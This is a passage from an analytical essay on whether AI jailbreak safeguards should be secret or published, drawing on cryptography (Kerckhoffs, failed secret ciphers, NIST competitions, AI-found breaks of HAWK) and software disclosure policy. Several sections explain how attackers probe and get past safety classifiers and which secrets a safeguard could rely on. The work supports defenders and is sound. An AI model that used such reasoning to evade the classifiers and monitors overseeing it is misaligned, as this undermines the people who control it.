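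Under this principle, keeping the design secret can still add some security. Shannon points out that an enemy's uncertainty about the type of cipher can count as part of the key. If an attacker considers 1,000 designs equally likely, that uncertainty is worth log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits, and multiplies the attacker's work by up to 1,000. But a designer could get the same benefit by making the key 10 bits longer, which takes almost no extra effort and still works after the design leaks. Shannon calls the assumption that the enemy knows the system "pessimistic and hence safe", and realistic in the long run, because the enemy will probably find out eventually.

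### Why a key makes a good secret

A key is small. AES-128, a version of the Advanced Encryption Standard that protects much of the world's internet traffic, uses a 16-byte (128-bit) key. The key is random, so knowing the design or someone else's key doesn't help an attacker guess it. Trying all 2^128 possible keys at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years.

Different users have different keys, so a thief who steals one can't read everyone's messages. Users can also replace a stolen key without replacing the cipher. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, concludes more generally that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and make them easy to replace.

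Kerckhoffs recognized that replacing keys has limits. Some of his contemporaries argued that a cipher needed to hold for only three or four hours, because battlefield orders soon go out of date and the army could always change its keys. Kerckhoffs agreed that changing keys was essential but thought it unwise to rely on doing so during a long campaign. He also pointed out that an enemy who solved one message could instantly read every other message sent with the same key. A universal jailbreak creates a similar problem, because attackers can reuse it until the developer blocks it.

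### Three secret designs that failed

DVDs went on sale in 1996 with a secret scrambling system meant to stop copying. In October 1999, programmers extracted a key from a software player and released DeCSS, a program that unscrambled the discs. Within weeks, the programmer Frank Stevenson published an analysis showing that the cipher itself was weak.

The MIFARE Classic, a contactless card introduced in 1994, used a secret cipher to protect transit passes and building entry cards. In December 2007, Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz showed that they had worked out much of the cipher by photographing the chip's circuits. Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands reconstructed the rest in 2008 and showed how to recover a card's keys quickly with ordinary equipment.

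TETRA is a radio standard from 1995 that many police forces and emergency services use. Manufacturers could see its ciphers only if they agreed to keep them secret. In July 2023, the Dutch company Midnight Blue announced that it had extracted the ciphers from a radio. One of them, TEA1, took an 80-bit key but secretly reduced it to 32 bits.

| System | Introduced | Publicly exposed | Gap | Effective key length | Time to try every key at a billion per second |
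|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD scrambling | 1996 | October 1999 | 3 years | 40 bits | 18 minutes |
| MIFARE Classic | 1994 | December 2007 | 13 years | 48 bits | 3 days |
| TETRA's TEA1 | 1995 | July 2023 | 28 years | 32 bits | 4 seconds |

These gaps are much longer than most for AI defenses, so secrecy may have delayed public breaks by years. But it didn't remove the flaws, and anyone who had found one earlier could have used it without disclosing it. As Hall and colleagues argue, the vulnerability is the flaw in the system, not the attack that exploits it. In TEA1's case, an outside reviewer with the design would have seen the shortened key at once. By the time the public learned of the flaws in the cards and radios, fixing them meant replacing hardware already in use around the world.

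Three failures can't show that all secret designs are weak, especially since people hear mainly about the ones that fail. The US National Security Agency kept its Skipjack cipher secret until 1998. Academics soon found attacks on a version with 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds (repeated scrambling steps), but nobody has published a practical break of the full version. A secret design can be strong if skilled people inside the organization attack it first, but outsiders can't tell whether they have.

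### Open competitions

The US standards agency NIST chose AES through an open competition, announcing 15 candidates in 1998 and adopting the winner as a standard in 2001. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, cites an estimate that about a third of the candidates had public breaks within 12 months. The winner has lasted much longer. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), the best attack on the full cipher is only about four times faster than trying every key.

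NIST later ran a larger process to find post-quantum schemes, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. It posted 69 submissions in December 2017, and researchers broke the first of them within days. By the end of the first round in January 2019, they had broken 21. One attack recovered a secret in under a minute, and another forged signatures in under a second. By December 2023, Bernstein counted 33 broken submissions.

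| Group of submissions | Number | Broken by December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All first-round submissions | 69 | 33 (48%) |
| Unbroken at the end of round 1 | 48 | 12 (25%) |
| Of these, chosen by NIST for round 2 | 28 | 10 (36%) |
| Of these, not chosen | 20 | 2 (10%) |

The schemes NIST chose went on to fail more often than the unbroken ones it passed over. That may be because researchers spent more time attacking schemes that could become standards. If so, the 18 unbroken schemes that NIST didn't choose are not necessarily safer. The record of AI defenses has the same problem, since a defense may be unbroken only because few researchers have attacked it.

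SIKE, an encryption scheme, survived much longer. It used a method researchers had studied since 2011, and NIST advanced it to a fourth round in July 2022. A few weeks later, Castryck and Decru, in *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, broke its lowest security level in about an hour on a single processor core. The attack used extra information that the method requires the two parties to exchange. *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) reports about 20 hours for the highest level. Later improvements cut that to 11 seconds, according to Bernstein.

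Even so, the process worked, because NIST hadn't yet made SIKE a standard. Its designers lost years of work, but the public didn't have to replace anything. If the break had come after banks and governments adopted SIKE, they would have had to find and replace it everywhere while attackers read their messages. A fast break of a candidate is good news because it removes a weak scheme before anyone depends on it, whereas a short time to circumvention for a deployed system means that users are at risk.

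SIKE also shows that surviving for a decade doesn't prove a scheme is secure. No one has carefully measured how much competitions help. Bernstein (2024) can think of many more failures among algorithms chosen without competitions than among those chosen through them, but says it is hard to find research that systematically compares the risks of different selection methods.

### AI-assisted breaks in 2026

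In May 2026, NIST advanced nine candidates, including HAWK, to the third round of another competition, for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. NIST had warned that HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions" needed more study, according to a message quoted in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026). On July 28, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found a serious weakness in HAWK.

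Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised the model wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly advised it on managing the project. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a blog by the cryptographer Matthew Green, notes that the attack applied known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before and needed no fundamentally new mathematics.

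The attack lowered the estimated number of basic operations needed to break HAWK-512, the smaller of the two proposed versions, from 2^150 to at most 2^108. NIST requires a scheme to be at least as hard to break as AES-128, which it estimates would take about 2^143 operations. HAWK-512 therefore fell short by a factor of at least 2^35, or about 34 billion, even though nobody can carry out the attack on it today. Anthropic recovered keys only from HAWK-256, a smaller version that the designers had provided as a target.

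Anthropic had told HAWK's designers about the result in June. An outside cryptographer confirmed it within about five hours of the public announcement, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026). They could act so quickly because HAWK had no users to move to another scheme.

*AI Broke a NIST Candidate* reports that another researcher had used GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different route, with a weaker result. An AI model also found an error in the security proof for KINDI, one of the 69 post-quantum submissions, and produced a working attack. Bernstein had counted KINDI as unbroken in 2023.

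AI has also begun to test the standards that came out of the post-quantum process. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic released four papers on the mathematics behind two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. One paper describes a new quantum attack, but Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that it would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three support the standards' security. DiMolfetta and Dille (2026) report in *Post-post-quantum encryption?* that experts took the result as a reason to make encryption schemes easier to replace. If a design may fail, users need to be able to change it as well as the keys.

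### What would a safeguard's key be?

In cryptography, the intended reader has a key that the enemy lacks. Shannon notes that a system with only one possible key has no secrecy, because the enemy has the same information as the intended reader. A public chatbot is similar because attackers and honest users open the same kind of account and type into the same box, so the developer can tell them apart only by their behaviour. Several parts of a safeguard could still serve as a key.

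| Possible key | Small | Random | Different for each user | Easy to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher key, for comparison | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Classifier's weights | No | Partly | No | No, needs retraining |
| Blocking threshold | Yes | No | Possibly | Yes, within a narrow range |
| Random choice of classifier | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Only if the developer has spare classifiers |
| Per-user rules | Fairly | No | Yes | Yes |
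| Login for a vetted account | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The classifier's weights make a poor secret key, although keeping them private stops attackers from practising on a copy. Every user faces the same weights, so a jailbreak that works for one person will probably work for everyone. Replacing the weights through retraining is slow, and the new classifier may keep the old one's weaknesses if it is trained on similar data.

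A classifier's blocking threshold is easy to change but provides little secrecy. The developer has a limited range to choose from, because a threshold set too low blocks too many honest users and one set too high misses too many harmful messages. If 100 settings are acceptable, keeping the choice secret adds less than 7 bits of secrecy. An attacker also doesn't need to know the setting, only to find a harmful message that scores below it.

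Random variation can help more. Suppose a developer trains ten classifiers and picks one at random to check each message, and an attacker has a prompt that gets past only one of them. Each attempt then has a 10% chance of success, so the attacker needs ten attempts on average. If the developer bans an account after three blocked attempts, each account has about a 27% chance of success (1 − 0.9³), and the attacker needs about four accounts on average. This makes attacks slower and easier to notice, but not impractical. Doubling the attacker's work would take ten more classifiers, while a cipher designer can do it by adding one bit to the key. The calculation also assumes that the classifiers fail on different prompts, but classifiers built in similar ways may well share weaknesses, as the success of McKenzie and colleagues' transferred attack suggests.

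A random secret also helps only if the attacker has to guess it. Data Sentinel's secret key didn't stop the attacker in *The Attacker Moves Second*, presumably because the attacker could fool the model that checked the text without knowing the key.

Per-user rules limit what a jailbreak can achieve. A cooking company's assistant could refuse every topic except cooking, so a jailbreak written for a general chatbot might fail against it. But the rules follow from the customer's business, so an attacker can often guess them. Such narrow rules also don't suit a general assistant, which has to answer questions on almost any subject.

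The login for a vetted account has all four properties of a good key. OpenAI could publish exactly how its Daybreak Blue programme for security professionals checks logins, and that would not let anyone in. It could also cancel a stolen login quickly. So Kerckhoffs's principle applies well to access limits. But a login shows only that someone passed the vetting, not what that person intends to do. Everyone else uses the public version of the model, whose refusal training and classifiers have no key.

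### Where the comparison breaks down

Public-key schemes let strangers communicate securely. They rely on hardness assumptions, which are beliefs that nobody can efficiently solve a certain mathematical problem, such as factoring a very large number. If the security proof is right, breaking the scheme means solving the problem, so researchers know what to study. Nobody has a comparable assumption for defenses against jailbreaks. A classifier learns from examples, and finding a prompt that it gets wrong isn't known to require solving a hard mathematical problem.

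This difference is smaller than it appears. Green notes that too few people have studied even the older problems to rule out better attacks, and SIKE failed despite years of study. AES doesn't rest on a famous hard problem either, and people trust it mainly because experts have tried for decades to break it and failed. Jailbreak defenses could earn trust in the same way, but so far attackers have usually broken them.

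Cryptographers also agree much more closely on what counts as a break. Bernstein counts a scheme as broken if attacking it is known to take less computation than attacking AES-128. By that rule, one submission failed by only 7 bits, even though the attack takes 2^136 operations, far beyond any real attacker. Cryptographers argue about how to measure the resources an attack needs, but anyone can check a recovered key by running the code. AI safeguards have neither an agreed definition of a break nor such a simple check.

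AI developers also have less time for testing than cryptographers do. NIST took nearly seven years to turn its first post-quantum submissions into standards. Private testing organizations had 36 days with GPT-5.6 before it launched, and the next model followed within months. An AI developer that spent seven years testing its defenses would be protecting a model that nobody used any more. Organizations could keep using their existing ciphers while NIST evaluated new ones, but a new AI model may have dangerous abilities that its predecessor's safeguards never had to control.

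### Why these differences call for more scrutiny

Each of these differences is a reason to want more outside scrutiny, even though someone could also take them as reasons for AI developers to ignore cryptography's advice. Without a mathematical argument that a safeguard is strong, the main evidence is that capable people have tried to break it and failed. With no agreed definition of a break, a developer that grades its own safeguard has a lot of freedom to decide that it passed. And when there is little time, more people need to examine the safeguard at the same time.

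AI can speed up the review itself, as it did with HAWK. Anthropic and several universities have released CryptanalysisBench, a set of ciphers for testing how well AI models find attacks. Its developers suggest that designers use it to stress-test candidates before deployment (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*). *Claudini*'s agents have already done similar work against an open-weight AI filter. But finding flaws faster helps only if people can check them. Mythos Preview found an attack on a weakened version of AES in a week, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to confirm it, and many jailbreaks are as hard to check.

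A developer can have its design scrutinized without publishing it, by showing it to selected testers. But publication lets more people examine the design, and nobody knows in advance who will find the flaw. The supervisor of the HAWK attack wasn't a specialist and might not have made a list of approved reviewers. Publishing a flaw is riskier when the safeguard is in use, because attackers can exploit it immediately. That risk didn't arise with HAWK, which wasn't protecting anyone's messages.

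Cryptographers sometimes release weakened targets, which suggests a compromise. HAWK's designers published HAWK-256 so that people could attack it in practice and learn about the full-size versions. An AI developer could likewise release a complete classifier, including its weights and training data, that guards something harmless, such as peanut recipes. Outsiders could then attack the method without getting dangerous answers, and anyone could check whether an answer contained the recipe. An attack on the practice version might also work on the real classifier, so the developer would need to release the practice version early enough to fix what people found.

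## Disclosure and secrecy in software security

HAWK had no users when Anthropic's model found its weakness, but people usually find software flaws in programs already in use. Whoever finds a flaw has to decide whom to tell and when. Security researchers have argued about this since the late 1980s, when they began trading reports on email lists.

### Why deadlines arose

Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything about a flaw at once. Users learn of the danger, but so do attackers, often before a fix exists. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder privately tells the vendor (the company or project that makes the software) and publishes later, to allow time for a fix. Hall and colleagues report that security researchers widely regard both the private report and the later publication as best practice, because the vendor can act first and everyone else affected finds out later.

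Coordinated disclosure originally let the vendor decide how long to delay publication of a flaw. The researchers at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, had worked this way for over a decade before they joined the team. Project Zero (2019) recalls that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. A vendor that thinks nobody else knows about a flaw has little reason to hurry, but attackers regularly find the same flaws on their own. The team therefore gave vendors 90 days, after which it would publish the details even if there was no fix.

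Vendors nearly always meet the deadline. Of the 1,927 flaws Project Zero reported between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day grace period. The team published the other 60 without a fix. These figures don't show how quickly vendors would have acted without a deadline, and the team acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without deadlines.

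Project Zero argued that publishing those few unfixed flaws gave attackers little help. A report usually covered only one part of a working attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have found another flaw. That argument depended on attacks being hard to develop.

### Anderson's symmetry argument

Deadlines determine when a flaw is published, but vendors must also decide whether to let outsiders study the design. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that under ideal conditions this choice makes no difference to security.

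Suppose a program has many bugs, and an hour of random testing finds bug i at a rate of E_i. The chance that the bug is still there after t hours of testing is e^(−E_i t). An attacker who starts at that point finds bugs at a total rate of

Σ E_i e^(−E_i t) ≈ K/t

where K depends on how good the code was to begin with. The rate falls slowly because testers find the easy bugs first and leave the hard ones. In the appendix to a later paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson shows that the number of bugs with a discovery rate near ε is roughly proportional to 1/ε. The sum then becomes the integral of K e^(−εt) over ε, which is K/t. If K is 1, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a bug in a program that has had 10,000 hours of testing.

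Now suppose the vendor hides the design, which makes every bug λ times harder to find. If this hampers only the attacker, the rate drops to K/(λt). But if the testers can't see the design either, each E_i becomes E_i/λ for them too:

Σ (E_i/λ) e^(−E_i t/λ) ≈ (1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t

If hiding the design makes each bug take five times as long to find (λ = 5), 10,000 hours of testing remove only as many bugs as 2,000 hours would with the design available. More bugs remain, but the attacker is slowed by the same factor and so still needs 10,000 hours to find one.

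Most companies fall between these cases, because their staff can see the design and outsiders can't. Suppose staff test for s hours, and outsiders who report what they find test for u hours without the design. The attacker's rate is then K/(λs + u). If the company published the design and outsiders tested for v hours, the rate would be K/(s + v). Publishing therefore improves security only if v exceeds u by more than (λ − 1)s. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. With λ = 4 and 1,000 hours of staff testing, publishing would have to attract more than 3,000 extra hours of outside testing. A prominent system could attract that much, though an obscure one might attract none. Anthropic's 2025 demo drew about 3,700 hours in a week from people who passed at least one level, but it offered prizes and a live model to attack.

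### Where the symmetry breaks

The result assumes that there are enough bugs for statistics to apply, that they are independent and follow the same distribution, that people find them at random, and that the vendor fixes each one as soon as someone finds it. Real software departs from all these assumptions, and Anderson wanted to draw attention to the departures, which the table lists. The last column is partly a judgment, because Anderson doesn't always say which side benefits.

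| Departure | What happens | Tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Time lags | Attackers can quickly check open code for a new type of flaw, while fixes reach users late | Secrecy, for a while |
| Cost of repairs | Testers with the code find more bugs at first, and staff must fix them all | Secrecy |
| Growing complexity | New features bring new bugs, and commercial vendors tend to add features faster | Openness |
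| Related bugs | One discovery leads to many others, or one protection stops a whole class of attack | Either |
| Code quality | Programmers may take more care when others will read their work | Openness |
| Quality of testing | Users of open software may report bugs better, but hostile testers find more and may prefer popular closed products | Either |
| Government policy | Agencies may want to exploit a flaw themselves before the vendor fixes it | Openness |
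| Rush to market | Vendors ship products with bugs they know about | Openness |
| Industry structure | When many companies supply parts, obscure designs help each of them avoid blame | Openness |
| Public image | Vendors keep quiet about bugs until publicity forces them to act | Openness |
| Focus of testing | New testers find bugs that earlier ones missed, but open code shows attackers which parts are new | Either |
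| Division of work | The least experienced programmers may write the dull parts, where failures are common | Either |
| Concentrated attack | An enemy can put great effort into a part that volunteers find boring | Secrecy |
| Cooperation | Volunteers may take pride in fixing bugs or leave the work to others, while paid staff are easier to coordinate | Either |

Related bugs can make a system fail suddenly. Banks had used special processors to protect cash machine PINs for about 20 years with no published attacks, but few people outside the payment industry had examined the processors, so the lack of attacks was not evidence that they were secure. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

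Anderson also describes a case where defenders can hardly win. A program has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker can use any one of them, and finding one takes about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours has only about a 0.1% chance of finding that same bug.

Eric Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) argued for delaying disclosure. As Anderson recounts, Rescorla studied databases of known flaws and found that finding flaws reduced the number remaining very slowly, if at all. If flaws are that plentiful and unrelated, fixing one barely protects the people who install the patch, while publishing the flaw makes everyone else easy to attack. At the same workshop, Arora, Telang and Xu argued for faster disclosure or for making vendors more liable for flaws.

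GPT-5.6's record resembles Rescorla's case, since the British institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. But jailbreaks often share a cause, so reporting one can lead to a repair that stops many others. For example, Anthropic made a whole class of attacks harder when it began checking questions and answers together.

### Swire's conditions

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire tries to explain why computer scientists usually favour openness while soldiers favour secrecy. He argues that the choice depends on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Openness is best when disclosure mainly helps defenders, and secrecy is best when it mainly helps attackers. If disclosure greatly helps both, defenders may do best to share information only among themselves. If it helps neither much, as with facts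 that are already public, the choice hardly matters.

How much secrecy helps depends most on whether attackers can try repeatedly. A hidden guard post at a military base may surprise the first raiding party but not the tenth. Attackers can easily probe a firewall or a copy of a program thousands of times, so hiding how it works protects it less than it would protect a base.

The security researcher Dave Aitel objected that software offers no first-attack advantage, because an attacker can run a program as often as necessary. *Security & Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004) quotes Swire's reply that an attacker can't do this when the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker lacks continuous access. A commercial AI classifier runs on its developer's servers, so how much secrecy helps depends on how quickly the developer cuts off people who probe it. An attacker who can send 660,000 queries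 can test the classifier nearly as freely as someone who has a copy.

Swire's other conditions concern who needs the information. A general can tell friendly troops about a new defense without telling the enemy, and can order the troops to use it. Disclosure is more valuable when many outsiders need the defense and nobody can inform only the honest ones or order them to adopt it. The smaller companies that build products on open-weight models are in this position, since they need safeguards and no authority will provide any.

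### What happened after disclosure

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) estimated that publicly disclosing a software flaw made vendors 137% more likely to patch it, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. They used records from CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of flaws, and SecurityFocus, a security website. Vendors also patched severe flaws sooner, and open-source projects were faster than closed-source vendors.

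Comparing published and unpublished flaws can mislead, because the finders didn't choose at random which ones to publish. Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted how long flaws in the researchers' data for 2001 to 2003 went unpatched, and presented the curve as a challenge to the popular belief that publicity speeds up repairs. But the plot doesn't account for severity. If finders tended to report the worst flaws privately, vendors would have had another reason to fix those first.

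Releasing working attack code may have a different effect from announcing a flaw. TMCnet (2020) carried a press release about a study by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute of 473 exploited flaws. According to the release, publishing attack code before a patch existed gave criminals a head start without making companies treat the flaw as more urgent. Kenna sells software that helps companies decide what to patch first, so it had a commercial interest in the subject.

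Disclosure has its largest measured effect on attackers. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) searched records of files downloaded on 11 million computers for attacks that exploited software flaws before the flaws were public. They found 18 flaws exploited this way, including 11 that nobody had known were in use that early. After disclosure, the number of attacks using these flaws rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

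That rise is a serious drawback of disclosure, but the study also found that flaws do harm before they are disclosed. Attackers had been using them for 312 days on average before the public learned of them, and in one case for 30 months. Most of those early attacks hit only a few computers, probably chosen targets, while the later ones spread widely. The number of attacks is a poor measure of harm, because one break-in at a defence company may matter more than thousands on home computers. The sample also contains only flaws that attackers had already found, so it can't show what happens when a defender finds a flaw first.

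*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares full and limited disclosure of software flaws. The researchers used 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms, according to their post on an LSE blog. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target population, and it raised the risk of a first attack. The total number of attacks was about the same under both methods, but they started and ended sooner under full disclosure. An earlier start is dangerous for a company that patches slowly, even if the total doesn't change.

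### How AI shortened the time to exploit

Attackers have long moved quickly once a flaw is public. Bilge and Dumitras cite an earlier study of flaws disclosed between 2000 and 2007, in which 94% of the exploits in three public archives appeared within 30 days of disclosure. But in their own data on attacks in the wild, an exploit appeared within 30 days for 42% of the flaws used against ordinary computers.

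In December 2025, attackers targeted more than 50 organizations within hours of someone publishing demonstration code for React2Shell, a flaw in a common tool for building websites, according to SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*.

AI has also made it easier to deduce a flaw from its fix. A patch shows which lines of code the vendor changed, so a skilled person could always find the flaw by comparing versions, but this took hours of reading. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, says that finding the relevant change now takes minutes and getting an explanation from a language model takes seconds. Even an announcement without details can prompt a search. In July 2026, researchers mentioned a flaw in the Fastjson software library before releasing the technical details, and other people investigated and produced working exploits.

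The Fastjson case is relevant to a trial that Project Zero began in July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would name the vendor and product but give no technical details. It wanted to warn companies that use the vendor's code in their own products. Willis (2025) called this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". That is less reassuring if an AI system can search the named product for the flaw at almost no cost.

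In November 2026, Project Zero changed its deadlines. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that it's now reasonable to assume attackers need no time to turn a patch into an exploit, though this is an imperfect model. The table shows when the details of two example flaws would become public under each policy.

| Policy | In force | Flaw fixed on day 47 | Flaw fixed on day 83 |
|---|---|---|---|
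| Full 90 | 2020 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| 90+30 | 2021 to November 2026 | Day 77 | Day 113 |
| Full 90 | From November 13, 2026 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Full 60 | From February 2, 2027 | Day 60 | Day 60, before the fix |
| Full 30 | From January 3, 2028 | Day 30, before the fix | Day 30, before the fix |

The extra 30 days in the 2021 policy gave users time to install a patch before the details were published. Willis (2021) explained that the 2020 rule had not noticeably sped up patches, and that vendors worried about publishing details while most users were still unprotected. But the extra 30 days also made defenders wait longer for details they could use to test patches or detect attacks. Silvanovich dropped the extra period because attackers can now work out the details from the patch almost immediately, so withholding them creates a false sense of secrecy.

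Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a similar change for software flaws the company reports to others. From January 1, 2027, vendors will have 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, instead of 90. Anthropic says it increasingly sees different people finding the same flaw, because if one model can find a bug, another is likely to find it too.

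A simple model with invented numbers shows why this favours shorter deadlines. Suppose a flaw once had a 5% chance of rediscovery within 90 days. If AI makes rediscovery ten times as frequent, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Cutting the deadline to 30 days lowers it to about 16%, but only if the vendor can fix the flaw in that time. Anthropic will agree on longer schedules for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. Vendors also told Project Zero that some of them might stop trying if a deadline were too short to meet.

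Security professionals disagree about whether AI strengthens the case for publishing attack code. Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7 argues in SC Media that well-funded attackers will write their own code, while defenders can give published code to an AI model and get detection rules within seconds. Patrick Fussell, who leads attack simulation teams at IBM, worries more about less skilled attackers. They once needed practice to use a published technique, which gave defenders time. Fussell predicts in IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* that experts will increasingly share new techniques in private groups, even though this makes it harder for newcomers to learn.

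### Publishing a flaw and publishing a defense

All of this evidence is about publishing flaws. A report about a flaw shows attackers where to get in, and it loses most of its value to them once everyone has installed the fix. A paper about a defense may help attackers for as long as the defense is in use, even though it doesn't contain a way in. The 100,000-fold rise that Bilge and Dumitras measured is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a developer explains how its classifier works.

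Software engineers openly publish how they protect a program's memory. In a common attack called a stack overflow, the attacker sends a program more data than it has room for. The excess can overwrite a stored address that determines which code runs next, which lets the attacker take control. One protection, called a canary, puts a random value beside that address and stops the program if the value has changed. Another, address randomisation, puts the parts of the program in random places in memory each time it starts, so the attacker doesn't know which address to write.

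Someone who has read every paper on address randomisation still has to guess the memory address. If there are 65,536 possible positions, a guess will almost always be wrong, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. The protection can fail if the attacker gets the program to reveal an address, but the published design doesn't contain that address. Other memory protections have no secret. Processors can block anything stored in the part of memory meant for data from running, and knowing this rule doesn't let an attacker break it.

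Banks, email providers and game companies usually keep their detection rules private. Suppose a bank reviews every transfer of $5,000 or more to a new recipient. A thief who knows the rule can send $4,900 instead. The rule works only while thieves don't know it, because they can easily change the amount and the bank can't review every transfer. Email providers and game companies have the same problem, because spammers can reword a message and cheaters can make their play look more human.

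These companies' filters are only partly secret, since engineers discuss the general methods of spam filtering in public. SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, also publishes its rules, but each mail server that runs it can learn from its own users' mail, which a spammer can't see.

Secrecy helps most when the attacker doesn't find out what gave the attack away. In an early draft, Swire used the variable L for how much an attacker learns from each attempt. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) notes that secret surveillance keeps L low. For example, a game company can wait several weeks and then ban many cheaters at once, so the cheaters can't tell which action exposed them.

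### Which of the two a classifier resembles

| | Address randomisation | Fraud detector | AI classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it relies on | A random secret | Patterns in behaviour | Patterns in text or activations |
| What the design gives an attacker | Little without the secret | Ideas for looking honest | Ideas for looking harmless |
| What a failed attempt reveals | Usually only that the guess was wrong | Little, if the bank acts later | At once, that the prompt failed |
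| How the operator changes it | Restarts the program | Edits rules or retrains | Moves a threshold or retrains |
| Harm from one success | Often control of one computer | Usually a limited loss | Possibly serious help with a weapon |

One argument for treating a classifier like a memory protection is that attackers can try repeatedly. They see immediately when a classifier blocks a message, so L (how much they learn from each attempt) is high, and hiding the design helps less than it does for a bank. Other developers also need good classifiers, just as many software companies needed protection against stack overflows. Anderson observed that security conferences had filled with papers on canaries and similar tools, which may have shifted the advantage towards defenders. Secret work inside one company would not have spread in the same way.

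The argument for treating a safety classifier like a fraud detector is that it flags requests that look harmful, and an attacker can disguise a harmful request without changing its substance. The classifier also has no random secret that an attacker must guess. A chemistry teacher and a poisoner may ask the same question, so the developer can't block every suspicious request without also blocking honest users.

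The fraud detector is the closer match on this point. That similarity supports hiding the parts an attacker could adapt to directly, such as thresholds, weights and the signals that trigger an account review. It gives much less support for hiding the general method, which spam researchers have discussed openly for years. Account monitoring resembles fraud detection even more closely than a blocking classifier does, because the developer can delay its response and reveal less.

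But companies that fight fraud can tolerate failures that an AI developer can't. A bank can lose money to thieves every day and still make a profit, so its fraud detector only has to keep losses low. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons might do terrible damage the first time someone uses it. The bank also learns from the fraud it missed, because customers report missing money. An AI developer may never find out that its classifier missed a dangerous request, so it depends much more on outsiders to find the classifier's failures.

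## Whether published defenses help attackers or defenders more

Publishing how a safeguard works can help outsiders find more of its failures, but attackers can read the same details. Step 3 of the argument for secrecy is that attackers gain more from publication than defenders do. Nobody has measured either gain for an AI safeguard, but we can list the factors each depends on and look for evidence on each factor.

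### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, drew up such a list after a dispute over GPT-2, an early language model. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security, and its critics also made comparisons with that field. One of two students who published their own copy of GPT-2 objected that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month, while OpenAI was waiting several months.

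Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI researchers relied too heavily on conclusions from computer security about disclosing vulnerabilities, because the balance between attackers and defenders depends on conditions that differ from field to field.

Publication matters less if people would have obtained the knowledge anyway. Attackers learn that a safeguard exists from its first refusal, and they can sometimes infer its layers from response times, but they are unlikely to work out a classifier's weights. Among defenders, a large AI company could probably have invented activation classifiers by itself, but a ten-person company building on an open-weight model probably couldn't. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make, rather than use the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing.

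Each side also needs the skill and resources to use what it reads. Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to help attackers most in a "Goldilocks zone", where they can apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. For a paper on how a classifier works, these are people who can train a substitute classifier and practise attacks on it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. Such a group would probably gain more from a working prompt than from a paper on training methods, and a well-funded intelligence service may need neither. AI agents shift the zone toward less skilled attackers, because they help less skilled people apply a paper and more skilled people manage without one.

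Attackers can sometimes use defensive knowledge to improve their attacks. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to study how to detect such articles. When they removed the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless they retrained the detector on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason not to make a detector freely available, and the same reason applies directly to releasing a classifier's weights.

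Defenders benefit only if an adequate fix exists and reaches everyone who needs it. Software usually meets both conditions. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. A classifier on a hosted model, which runs on the developer's servers, falls in between. The developer can update it for everyone at once, but even after retraining on one attack, it will still misjudge some prompts because it learns from examples.

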